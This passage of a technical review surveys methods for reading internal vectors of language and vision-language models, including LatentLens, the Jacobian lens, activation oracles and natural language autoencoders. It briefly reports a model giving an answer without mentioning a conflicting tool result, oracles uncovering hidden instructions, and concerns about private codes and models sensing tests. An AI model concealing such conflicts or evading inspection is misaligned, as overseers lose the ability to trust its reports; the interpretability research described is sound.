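| Qwen2 with CLIP, layer 16 | "pole and trees in front of building" | code fragments such as ".isRequired" | "chantment", "onUpdate" |
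| LLaMA3 with CLIP, layer 24 | "tan/ yellow dog laying across young girls lap" | Gold, gold, white | GOLD, HEST and a code fragment |

The label in the third row is easier to interpret alongside the patch's other captions. They mention orange and burgundy, so the match is probably to the colour, and there may be no dog or girl in the picture. LatentLens can fail too. For another patch, two of the three captions matched around the characters "[ though", which describe nothing visible.

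### How many visual tokens resemble words?

Krojer and colleagues joined each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) to each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), training only the connector, on detailed captions. They also tested six existing vision-language models, including versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL. For each model, layer and lens, they took 100 image patches and counted a patch's visual token as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that any of the lens's top five words related to the patch. Averaged over all 15 models and all layers tested, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

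The results for individual models help explain the earlier belief. With the embedding lens, 34–62% of visual tokens were interpretable in the OLMo systems from the input onward, but less than 20% were in the Qwen2 systems, so a researcher who tried only one language model could have come to either conclusion. With the logit lens, the share stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine pairs, then rose to 60–80% in the late layers of the OLMo systems. Anyone who relied on that method would have seen words appear late in the model. LatentLens found that 60–85% of visual tokens were interpretable at almost every layer.

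The researchers also tried the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer before applying the unembedding matrix. Its average was higher than the logit lens's for LLaMA3 with SigLIP (8.9% versus 7.1%), but lower for the other three pairs tested. The lack of a learned correction therefore doesn't fully explain the logit lens's low scores.

In an image of written words, LatentLens labelled one visual token "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which could plausibly follow "couch". The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix, whose purpose is to predict the next token, so its labels may describe what could follow a word instead of the word itself.

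DINOv2 is the most informative encoder here because it learned from images without any text. With LLaMA3, LatentLens made 77.4% of DINOv2's visual tokens interpretable, compared with 62.3% for SigLIP, which learned from captions. Visual tokens can therefore resemble relevant words even if the vision encoder never learned from language. Yet the DINOv2 system wrote worse captions, scoring 4.5 out of 10 compared with 7.0 for SigLIP, so this resemblance is a poor predictor of how well the whole system describes images.

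The connector did learn from captions, however. To find out how much this matters, the team changed one part of the OLMo and CLIP system at a time:

| Change | Interpretable visual tokens | Top-five matches shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Single matrix as connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
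| Trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" | 38.1% | 0.0 |

A connector made of a single matrix works as well as the original three-layer network, so the vision encoder's vectors must already be arranged so that a linear map can take them to roughly the right words. This is good evidence for shared structure. But when the connector was trained only to report whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, most of the resemblance to words disappeared, and the remaining labels were generic words such as "upper" and "background". The visual tokens therefore end up close to fitting words because of training on captions. Changing only the random seed replaced about half of the top five matches, mostly with similar concepts, so a visual token has no uniquely correct label.

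### Early visual tokens match middle layers

LatentLens also records which layer each matching caption vector comes from. The closest matches for visual tokens at the input usually came from the middle of the language model rather than from its input. For OLMo with SigLIP, most of these matches came from layer 8, and for Qwen2 with SigLIP, visual tokens from every layer matched layer 16 best. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six existing models, although in Qwen2-VL the leap was only to layer 4.

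This accounts for part of the disagreement with earlier work. A visual token at the input can match every entry in the embedding table poorly and still resemble the vector for a word that the language model has already processed in context. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder and connector have done for the image what the language model's first layers do for text.

They support this by measuring the cosine between a token's vector at each layer and its input vector. In the frozen language models, this often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers for visual tokens, but often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens. This seems to show that the language model needs to do less processing on visual tokens, but the difference could also come from the size of their vectors. Visual tokens often have 10 to 100 times the norm (geometric length) of text tokens. Adding a vector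 of norm 1 at right angles to a vector of norm 100 changes its direction by about 0.6 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for a vector of norm 1. The language model might therefore add as much to visual tokens as to text tokens and still barely change the visual tokens' direction.

### What counted as interpretable

The 68% figure depends on a generous standard. GPT-5 was given the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A patch counted if GPT-5 accepted at least one of five words as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (conceptually related) or global (present elsewhere in the image). The abstract category included "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". Across ten of the models, 65% of the accepted words were concrete, 19% abstract and 16% global, so about a third did not name something visible in the box.

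The generous standard alone can't explain the result. LatentLens scored about 12% with the same captions and judge after 100 of 12,000 training steps, when the connector had learned almost nothing. That is a reasonable estimate of how often the judge accepts labels that don't depend on a working connector.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4%. Some agreement would happen by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa:

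κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each side gave its verdicts at random, but gave each verdict as often as it actually did. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reported value of 0.68 means GPT-5 achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance, and it implies a chance level of about 51%. This is substantial agreement, but the method's own developers labelled the cases. The result for a single layer of one model is also less certain than the overall average. If the true share is 70%, a sample of 100 patches will usually give a result between 61% and 79%.

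GPT-5 saw only the matching words, without their captions, because full sentences led it to find connections that weren't there. People, however, seem to benefit from the captions. The researchers looked at 50 cases with an interpretable top label and judged that the preceding words helped in 64% and misled in 8%.

The choice of captions may favour LatentLens. All its reference vectors come from descriptions of photographs, whereas the other lenses' outputs come from a vocabulary full of code fragments and word pieces from many languages. Even a random caption word, such as "white" or "tree", is more likely to fit a photograph than ".isRequired". The score of 12% after 100 training steps suggests that this advantage is limited. Restricting the embedding lens to words found in the captions would be a more direct test.

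The number of captions matters less. With 1% of the stored vectors, the average for three model pairs was 67.3%, compared with 71.6% for the full set. But the captions' subject matter limits what the lens can find. Visual Genome mostly describes everyday objects, which may partly explain why nouns make up nearly half of the matches. Krojer and colleagues expect less meaningful labels for specialised scientific images.

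They also tested whether better captions would change the labels. For 20 visual tokens, GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the best-matching captions, and the team kept the versions with the highest cosine similarity. This improved the match in 17 cases. For example, "A white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" (0.415) became "grand arched beige building" (0.463). In seven cases, a different word became the best match. A label is therefore only the best description available in the collection. A cosine of 0.463 is an angle of about 62 degrees, so even the improved caption leaves most of the vector's direction unexplained.

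### Neighbours of everything

LatentLens did much worse on some existing models. It averaged 86% on Molmo-7B but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to "hub neighbours", a few caption vectors that were the closest match for most visual tokens regardless of the image.

Hubs can arise if visual tokens share a large common part. Suppose every visual token is m + v, where m is the same for all images and v depends on the patch. Its inner product with a caption vector r is

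(m + v) · r = m · r + v · r

If m is large, the caption vectors that happen to point along m score highest for every image. The update corrects for this by subtracting the average of each number in a vector and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed separately for visual tokens and caption words. In the three models whose scores had dropped most, roughly 50–80% of visual tokens then had a fitting word at every layer. The overall average of 68% includes these three models' uncorrected scores, so it probably understates the share of visual tokens with a fitting word.

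Krojer and colleagues tried to test whether interpretable visual tokens, meaning those with fitting words, matter more for captions than uninterpretable ones. They removed about 30% of the tokens, taken from one group or the other. Some of the language models behaved strangely, and the team considered the results too preliminary to publish.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a lens that defines its reference vectors by their effects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small change to the vector h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last-layer vectors at that position and later ones. For small changes the relationship is approximately linear, so a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. The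 researchers average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens then reads a vector as follows:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h ) )

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling before prediction, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The Jacobian for a single text also reflects how the model uses the vector in that particular text. Averaging reduces this effect and keeps the vector's general tendency to make the model produce a word, immediately or later.

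The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. For example, suppose that vectors have two numbers, that the output vectors are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "grass", and that the remaining layers turn (0, 1) into (1, 0). For h = (0, 1), the logit lens gives "dog" a score of 0 and "grass" a score of 1, so its top word is "grass". The Jacobian lens first converts h to (1, 0), so its top word is "dog", which is correct.

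The new lens also uses reference vectors. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that a word's rank depends on the inner product between h and a single direction for that word, J_ℓᵀu_w, where u_w is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. Murphy and Brostow used the same directions to change "dog" to "elephant" in Qwen3-VL, and report that the change appeared only in the part of the image where they added the vector.

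*J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on the language model Gemma-3-4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens showed possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22–24. To test whether such words affect a model's answer, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a similar question about the number of legs and swapped the "spider" and "ant" components. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

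The lens has one direction for each vocabulary entry, so it has none for a concept that takes several tokens. For a patch of a clock tower, it might return "clock" and "tower" but not "clock tower". Gurnee and colleagues list this as a limitation and describe extensions for phrases. The linear approximation is also imperfect, and the labels are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

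Their paper gives only limited evidence about images. In one of its six introductory examples, the lens reveals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises an image of a face, but the main experiments on reporting and reasoning use text. A single example can't show how often the lens would give the right word for an image patch. However, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced public code and a demonstration on open models, and other groups soon applied the method to vision-language models.

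### Reading a dog in GLM-5.2

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a connector with about 50 million weights between a frozen vision encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only language model with 743 billion weights. To test whether the connector already delivers concepts or the language model builds them from simpler visual features, they compared the scores of "dog" and "grass" at each patch of a photograph of a dog on grass. The logit lens gave "grass" the higher score at every patch in the early layers, and "dog" began to score higher on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. With the Jacobian lens, "dog" scored higher on the dog's patches from layer 12 of 78, while "grass" still scored higher on the grass patches.

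Comparing two words this way could reflect the language model's general bias toward one of them. A control for this bias used six dog and six cat images. Its score was how often "dog" ranked above "cat" on dog images, minus how often it did so on cat images. From the first layer onward, the Jacobian lens could distinguish the two animals. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and it wrongly ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cat images until about layer 45.

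The embedding lens would have found almost nothing here, because the highest cosine similarity between a visual token and any word embedding averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. Lee and colleagues conclude that the connector delivers the concepts and the language model translates them into its own vocabulary. They also found that a simple classifier could separate the object from the background in the connector's output almost perfectly. This is weaker support for their conclusion, because a classifier can locate an object without identifying it.

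Their interventions are more convincing. When they added the "cat" direction, scaled to a fifth of the visual tokens' average norm, to the visual tokens of a dog, "cat" overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests, and the model's answers changed to "cat". The model still reported the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases. Adding random directions or the word's row in the unembedding matrix instead changed the answer in at most one test. Adding the "cat" direction to the question's text rather than the image had no effect.

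The result didn't carry over to three smaller Qwen3 systems, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The Jacobian lens read the images poorly, and steering changed at most one answer in 12. These systems answered the original questions correctly, so they had the information in some form. The Qwen3 and GLM systems differ in more than size, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that size explains the different results.

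### Subtracting the average photograph

Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the Jacobian lens to Qwen3-VL-8B in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. They calculated the Jacobians from questions about images instead of plain text. Because image tokens often greatly outnumber text tokens, they averaged each group separately and gave the groups equal weight. They also extended the calculation back from the language model, through the connector and into the vision encoder, which let them read the encoder's patch vectors with the language model's vocabulary.

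At first, the lens returned words such as "photo" and "image" for almost every picture. As with the hub neighbours in LatentLens, the likely cause is a large part that all images share. Huang and Wang removed it by subtracting the average vector μ of many ordinary photographs:

score of w = u_w · norm( J_ℓ (h − μ) )

The names of the pictured objects then ranked much higher. The test used 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object and did not ask the model any questions. Names became easier to read towards the end of the vision encoder and remained so through the connector. They became harder to read at the start of the language model and easier again in its later layers. This partly supports both earlier views, since fitting words are available before the language model begins, but its later layers still make them easier to read. Qwen3-VL was trained jointly, so the result may not carry over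 to a separately trained vision encoder.

Huang and Wang mapped individual patches by choosing a short list of words and colouring each patch according to the word that matched it best. One region containing a plant pot matched "cup" at layer 18 of the vision encoder and "plant" at layer 25. The maps look convincing, but picking the right word from a short list is easier than finding it in an open search.

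To get around the restriction to single tokens, they also described a concept with a set of words. When Qwen3-VL saw the Canadian flag and had to name the country, the lens read the model's vector just before the answer, and its ten highest-ranked tokens included "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada. Another procedure subtracted the average vector for other flags from this one and chose the set of words whose directions best rebuilt the difference. That set included "maple", which the lens had ranked only 116th.

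The effect of an intervention depended heavily on which words were chosen. When Huang and Wang exchanged only the "Canada" and "Australia" components, the model named the country as Australia but still gave its capital as Ottawa. When they replaced the part of the vector along 25 chosen directions for each country, the model gave the capital as Canberra. Across flag images, five such directions per country were enough to redirect nearly every answer about capitals, while about eight directions for different forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half.

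Much of the information the model uses about the country therefore lies outside the direction for its name. But the larger effect doesn't prove that the model represents Canada partly as "maple". The procedure chose directions that rebuilt the vector well, so replacing them changes more of the vector, whatever the words mean. The words that control the answer best also aren't always the most informative to a person. For example, the five most heavily weighted tokens for Canada included ".c", which doesn't describe a flag.

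## Can a model describe a vector in whole sentences?

The lenses return single words or, with extra work, sets of words. The words "dog", "grass" and "red" could describe a red dog on grass or a dog on red grass, but a sentence can specify which is red. Researchers have therefore trained language models, called verbalisers, to take a vector as input and describe it in sentences. However, a verbaliser can write a convincing description whether or not it is true.

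### Questions with known answers

Researchers can train a verbaliser using texts whose properties they already know. Suppose a chatbot has hidden instructions to talk like a pirate. Researchers record its vectors during a conversation, give them to a second language model with the question "What is the assistant's tone?", and train that model to answer "like a pirate". Pan and colleagues introduced this method, LatentQA, in 2024.

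In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models they call activation oracles on a wider range of tasks. The training set of about a million examples included questions about hidden instructions and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In a third task, the oracle received the vectors for some words in a text and predicted the words just before or after them. This task needs no labels because the text already contains the answers.

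The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each vector v, and in an early layer the researchers add v to the placeholder's own vector h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so that vectors from different layers all have a suitable size.

One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle had never received vectors from such models, but it named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

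Researchers can train oracles only on properties they can establish some other way, and a question can suggest its own answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained similar oracles and found that simple rewording changed their scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The paper's main method uses neither questions nor known answers.

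### A round trip through text

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, consists of two language models. The verbaliser V turns a vector h into a text z, and the reconstructor R estimates h from z. If the estimate is close to h, the text must have contained much of the information in h, and this can be checked without knowing in advance what h represents.

The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description in four or five short passages and contains one special token, whose embedding the researchers replace with a rescaled h. The vector enters the verbaliser much as a visual token enters a language model. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one h came from, which is about two-thirds of the way through the Claude models. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an offset converts the last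 token's vector into the reconstruction R(z).

Training tries to minimise the average squared error over many vectors and descriptions:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Before training, the verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer vector in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, record the vector at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This training gives the descriptions a readable style. However, the summaries are one model's guesses about another, and the researchers acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

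Reinforcement learning then replaces imitation with trial and error. For each vector, the verbaliser writes several descriptions and receives a reward for each:

r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

Suppose three descriptions of the same vector lead to errors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so training makes the third description more likely and the first less likely. The published method first takes the logarithm of each error, which doesn't change the ranking. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to produce h from these descriptions.

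This reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore also use a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe as a comparison with the verbaliser's habits after the supervised start. In its usual form, it is

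KL = Σ_w p(w) log( p(w) / p₀(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability that the verbaliser now gives to the next token w, and p₀(w) is the probability it gave after the supervised start. Raising "squirrel" from 10% to 50% contributes 0.5 × log 5, or about 0.8. Raising a meaningless string from 0.001% to 50% contributes about 5.4. A private code therefore gets a large penalty, but the penalty depends only on how usual the wording is, not on whether it is true.

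### What a score of 0.7 means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the average of all the vectors. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would have an FVE of 1. After the initial supervised training, the FVE is typically 0.3–0.4, and the finished systems reach 0.6–0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

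An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. How close a rebuilt vector is to the original therefore depends on how much the originals vary. The researchers rescale all vectors to length 1. If the rebuilt vectors have length 1 too, the squared error between an original and its reconstruction is 2(1 − cos). *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for its version of the measure. If the average vector is zero, guessing it gives an error of 1, so an FVE of 0.7 leaves an error of 0.3, or an angle of about 32 degrees. If the vectors share a large common part and guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, the same FVE leaves an error of 0.15, or about 22 degrees.

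The score doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true or that the text covers 70% of the concepts in the vector. A feature that strongly affects the model's next word might account for little of the variance. FVE is also a poor guide for comparing models. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests that checked whether they included information known to be available.

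Within a single training run, descriptions became more informative as FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy with the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83% to 86%.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed the training of autoencoders for the small model Qwen3-8B more closely. Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. This is probably because such details contribute little to the reconstruction score, so training replaces them with details that contribute more.

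### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into vectors, researchers can edit a description and test what the edit does to the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's own vector:

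Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α, which sets the strength of the edit, was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the vector outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

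The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might make that word more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoided this problem with an edit that mentioned no particular answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the vector at the end of that line, and the model gave odd answers more often than when they added a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses, but the behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

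### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders often produce descriptions with made-up details. In the rhyming couplet example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", although the prompt contained nothing similar.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors by having another model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original texts. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description gave the correct subject but included a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. Most false claims were, like this one, still related to the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several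 neighbouring tokens.

The reconstructor is only slightly useful for finding the errors. Deleting a true claim from a description usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful.

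Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by having a judge model compare the checkable claims with the text, then rewarding the verbaliser for true claims and penalising it for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they used the judge only in a short final phase. Accuracy then improved substantially with little harm to results on most other tests, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had deliberately added to the vector. This method also can't check claims about what the model is doing with the text, because the text doesn't contain that information.

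### Identifying a vector without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these errors arise because the method only requires a description to identify a vector well enough to rebuild it. They imagine a description that says a vector is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the vector. Removing the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false claim about the reader's social class, might then have little effect on the score. If the claim does affect the score, it does so by changing how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

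A private code takes this to the extreme. Suppose a model has only three vectors, for a squirrel, a bench and snow. The verbaliser calls them "a ferry leaving port", "a quiet library" and "burnt toast", and the reconstructor has learned the same list. It rebuilds every vector perfectly, so FVE is 1, but the descriptions explain nothing. In general, let c be any rule that exchanges texts one for one. If the verbaliser applies c to its output and the reconstructor first undoes it, then

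R( c⁻¹( c( V(h) ) ) ) = R( V(h) )

The loss is the same for every such code. The connector between a vision model and a language model has a similar freedom.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French. These changes reduced FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But the three phrases above would also survive translation, since a description of a ferry leaving port is still recognisable in French.

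Other evidence makes such a code unlikely. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took the published autoencoders for four open models and gave them vectors made by arithmetic, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Between 80% and 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, here "queen", and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The result also held for examples in which the description of the second added word alone, here "woman", never mentioned the answer. An arbitrary code would not be expected to produce the correct English word for a vector that was absent from the verbaliser's training.

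Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked individual explanations with methods that don't use the reconstruction score. In one case, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and the researchers later found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

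Šekrst and Geld credit the researchers with these checks but object that similar checks are unavailable for some of the most important claims, such as a claim that the model believes it is being tested. Making a test more realistic reduces how often the descriptions mention testing, but this might be because the vector represents artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief. Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies the vector from the part that explains its role, and testing the second part with edits like the one that replaced the rabbit.

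Their argument is a convincing criticism of the reconstruction score, but it doesn't show that most explanations are wrong. An explanation remains a hypothesis, however fluent, until editing it changes the model's behaviour as predicted. It then has roughly the same support as a concept direction that passes an intervention.

### Recovering the text first

The verbalisers described so far read a vector and interpret it in one step, so it is hard to tell where a false statement came from. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the task in two. First, a model tries to reconstruct the original text from the vector of the text's last token, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text. If that text names Carl Reiner as the host of an awards ceremony, readers can check whether an answer about the host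 came from it.

The first model begins by learning to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. It then writes eight versions of each text, which the researchers score for how well they support questions about the general meaning (35%) and details (35%), and for how many names and numbers they get right (30%). From these they form pairs of a better version z⁺ and a worse one z⁻. Training reduces

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(z⁺) / π₀(z⁺) ) − log( π(z⁻) / π₀(z⁻) ) ] )

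Here π(z) is the probability that the model now gives to a version z, π₀(z) is the probability it gave z before this round of training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better version gains probability relative to the worse one.

The table shows results for vectors from Llama-3.1-8B. UAV is an earlier verbaliser by the same team, and the two-stage rows use the smaller model Qwen3-4B to reconstruct the text. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats.

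| Method | General meaning | Details | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 | – |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 | – |
| UAV | 0.454 | 0.531 | – |
| Two-stage, before preference training | 0.346 | 0.433 | 1.5% |
| Two-stage, after four rounds | 0.625 | 0.623 | 36.6% |

Across all their systems, Zhao and colleagues report gains of up to 17.1 percentage points for general meaning and 9.3 for details over the strongest earlier method. Training only on the better versions, without contrasting them with worse ones, helped very little. The same judge model provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so part of the gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly.

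A test on medical summaries used a different judge to score meaning and simple rules to check names. The two-stage method invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87–99% for the earlier verbalisers. But it gave the right name in only 3%, so it mostly avoided errors by leaving names out. Its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% before preference training to 70% after, no better than answering without any information about the text.

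The researchers did not include natural language autoencoders in the comparison. The two methods also have different aims. Recovering the source text shows what the model has read, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues want to know what the model is doing with the text, so they consider verbatim copying a failure. Their descriptions are also too short to copy the whole input, since they are under 500 tokens and the input texts are longer.

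### From text to images

All these results concern vectors that language models compute from text, so they don't show that a verbaliser could describe the visual tokens of a squirrel photograph. Visual tokens have the right number of dimensions, but verbalisers trained on text have never received them as input, and they can differ greatly from text tokens in vector length. Several recent methods come close, but none describes visual tokens in whole sentences.

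One of them reads visual tokens according to a question. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, ask a vision-language model something like "Which word best describes the color of this object?" and calculate how small changes to the object's visual tokens would affect the answer. Averaged over some example images, this gives a matrix J for that question. The score of a word w for another object is

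score = u_w · J(v − v₀)

where u_w is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, v is the average of the object's visual tokens, and v₀ is the average over the example images. The calculation resembles the Jacobian lens, but a different question gives a different matrix, so the same patch of a taxi can yield "taxi", "yellow" or "metallic". For colours missing from the example images, the method was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the embedding lens and 72.1% for the complete model. Its answers are still single words. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) also extracts words from image tokens, using parts of the model that read printed text, and reports an edit that made a model describe an ant as an iPod.

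In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) built an activation oracle for visual content. It reads vectors from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model that generates images by gradually removing noise. A small network condenses the vectors of all the image patches into 64 vectors and passes them to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the oracle on about 2.5 million questions and answers about the finished images. Some were about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a".

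At step 6 of 28, the oracle answered questions about the final image more accurately than a vision-language model given the blurry picture available at that step. Its accuracy was consistently low when it received no vectors or vectors from a different image, so its answers didn't depend only on the question. This shows the approach can work for image patches. However, an image generator receives a written prompt, so some of what the oracle reads may come from language. A vision encoder such as DINOv2 would be a harder test.

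### From image to caption and back

The round trip of a natural language autoencoder has a counterpart for pictures, in which one model describes an image and another draws a new image from the description. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a study of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions of photographs, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 drew pictures from the captions alone. The researchers compared the pictures using vectors from the vision model DINOv3 and found that the new ones were much more similar to their originals than to random photographs. The new picture of a rainbow lorikeet, for example, had the right colours and posture, though fine details varied.

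This first test checks whether captions preserve what is visible in an image. A second test checks descriptions of neurons. For each neuron, the researchers had a "digital twin", a neural network trained on recordings from monkeys to predict that neuron's response to any image. From 1.2 million images, they used the twin to select the 15 predicted to excite the neuron most and the 15 predicted to excite it least. Gemini summarised the captions of each group as a description, such as a preference for glossy, eye-like shapes. Imagen drew new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

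A description passed if the neuron's response to the best new picture was in the top 5% of its responses to natural images, or in the bottom 5% for descriptions of what suppresses the neuron. The researchers could rotate, shift and resize the pictures to improve the response, so they did the same with random photographs as a control. V1 is an early stage of visual processing, and V4 is a later one.

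| Area and predicted response | Descriptions that passed | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, strong | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, weak | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, strong | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, weak | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The lower figure for V1 may mean that what suppresses its neurons is hard to put into words, since many of them respond to edges at precise angles. The test is easier than it appears from the table, because each neuron is judged only by its best picture. The twins predicted all the responses, so the study doesn't show how real neurons would respond to the new pictures.

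This test is stricter in one respect than the one natural language autoencoders must pass. Lad and colleagues did not train the captioner and the image generator together, so training could not have given the two a private code for the task. If Gemini had described an eye-like shape as "a ferry leaving port", Imagen would have drawn a ferry, and the neuron would probably not have responded. Researchers could test descriptions of a vision encoder's vectors in the same way. They wouldn't need a digital twin, because they could pass the new pictures through the encoder itself.

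## What would reverse-engineering the connection require?

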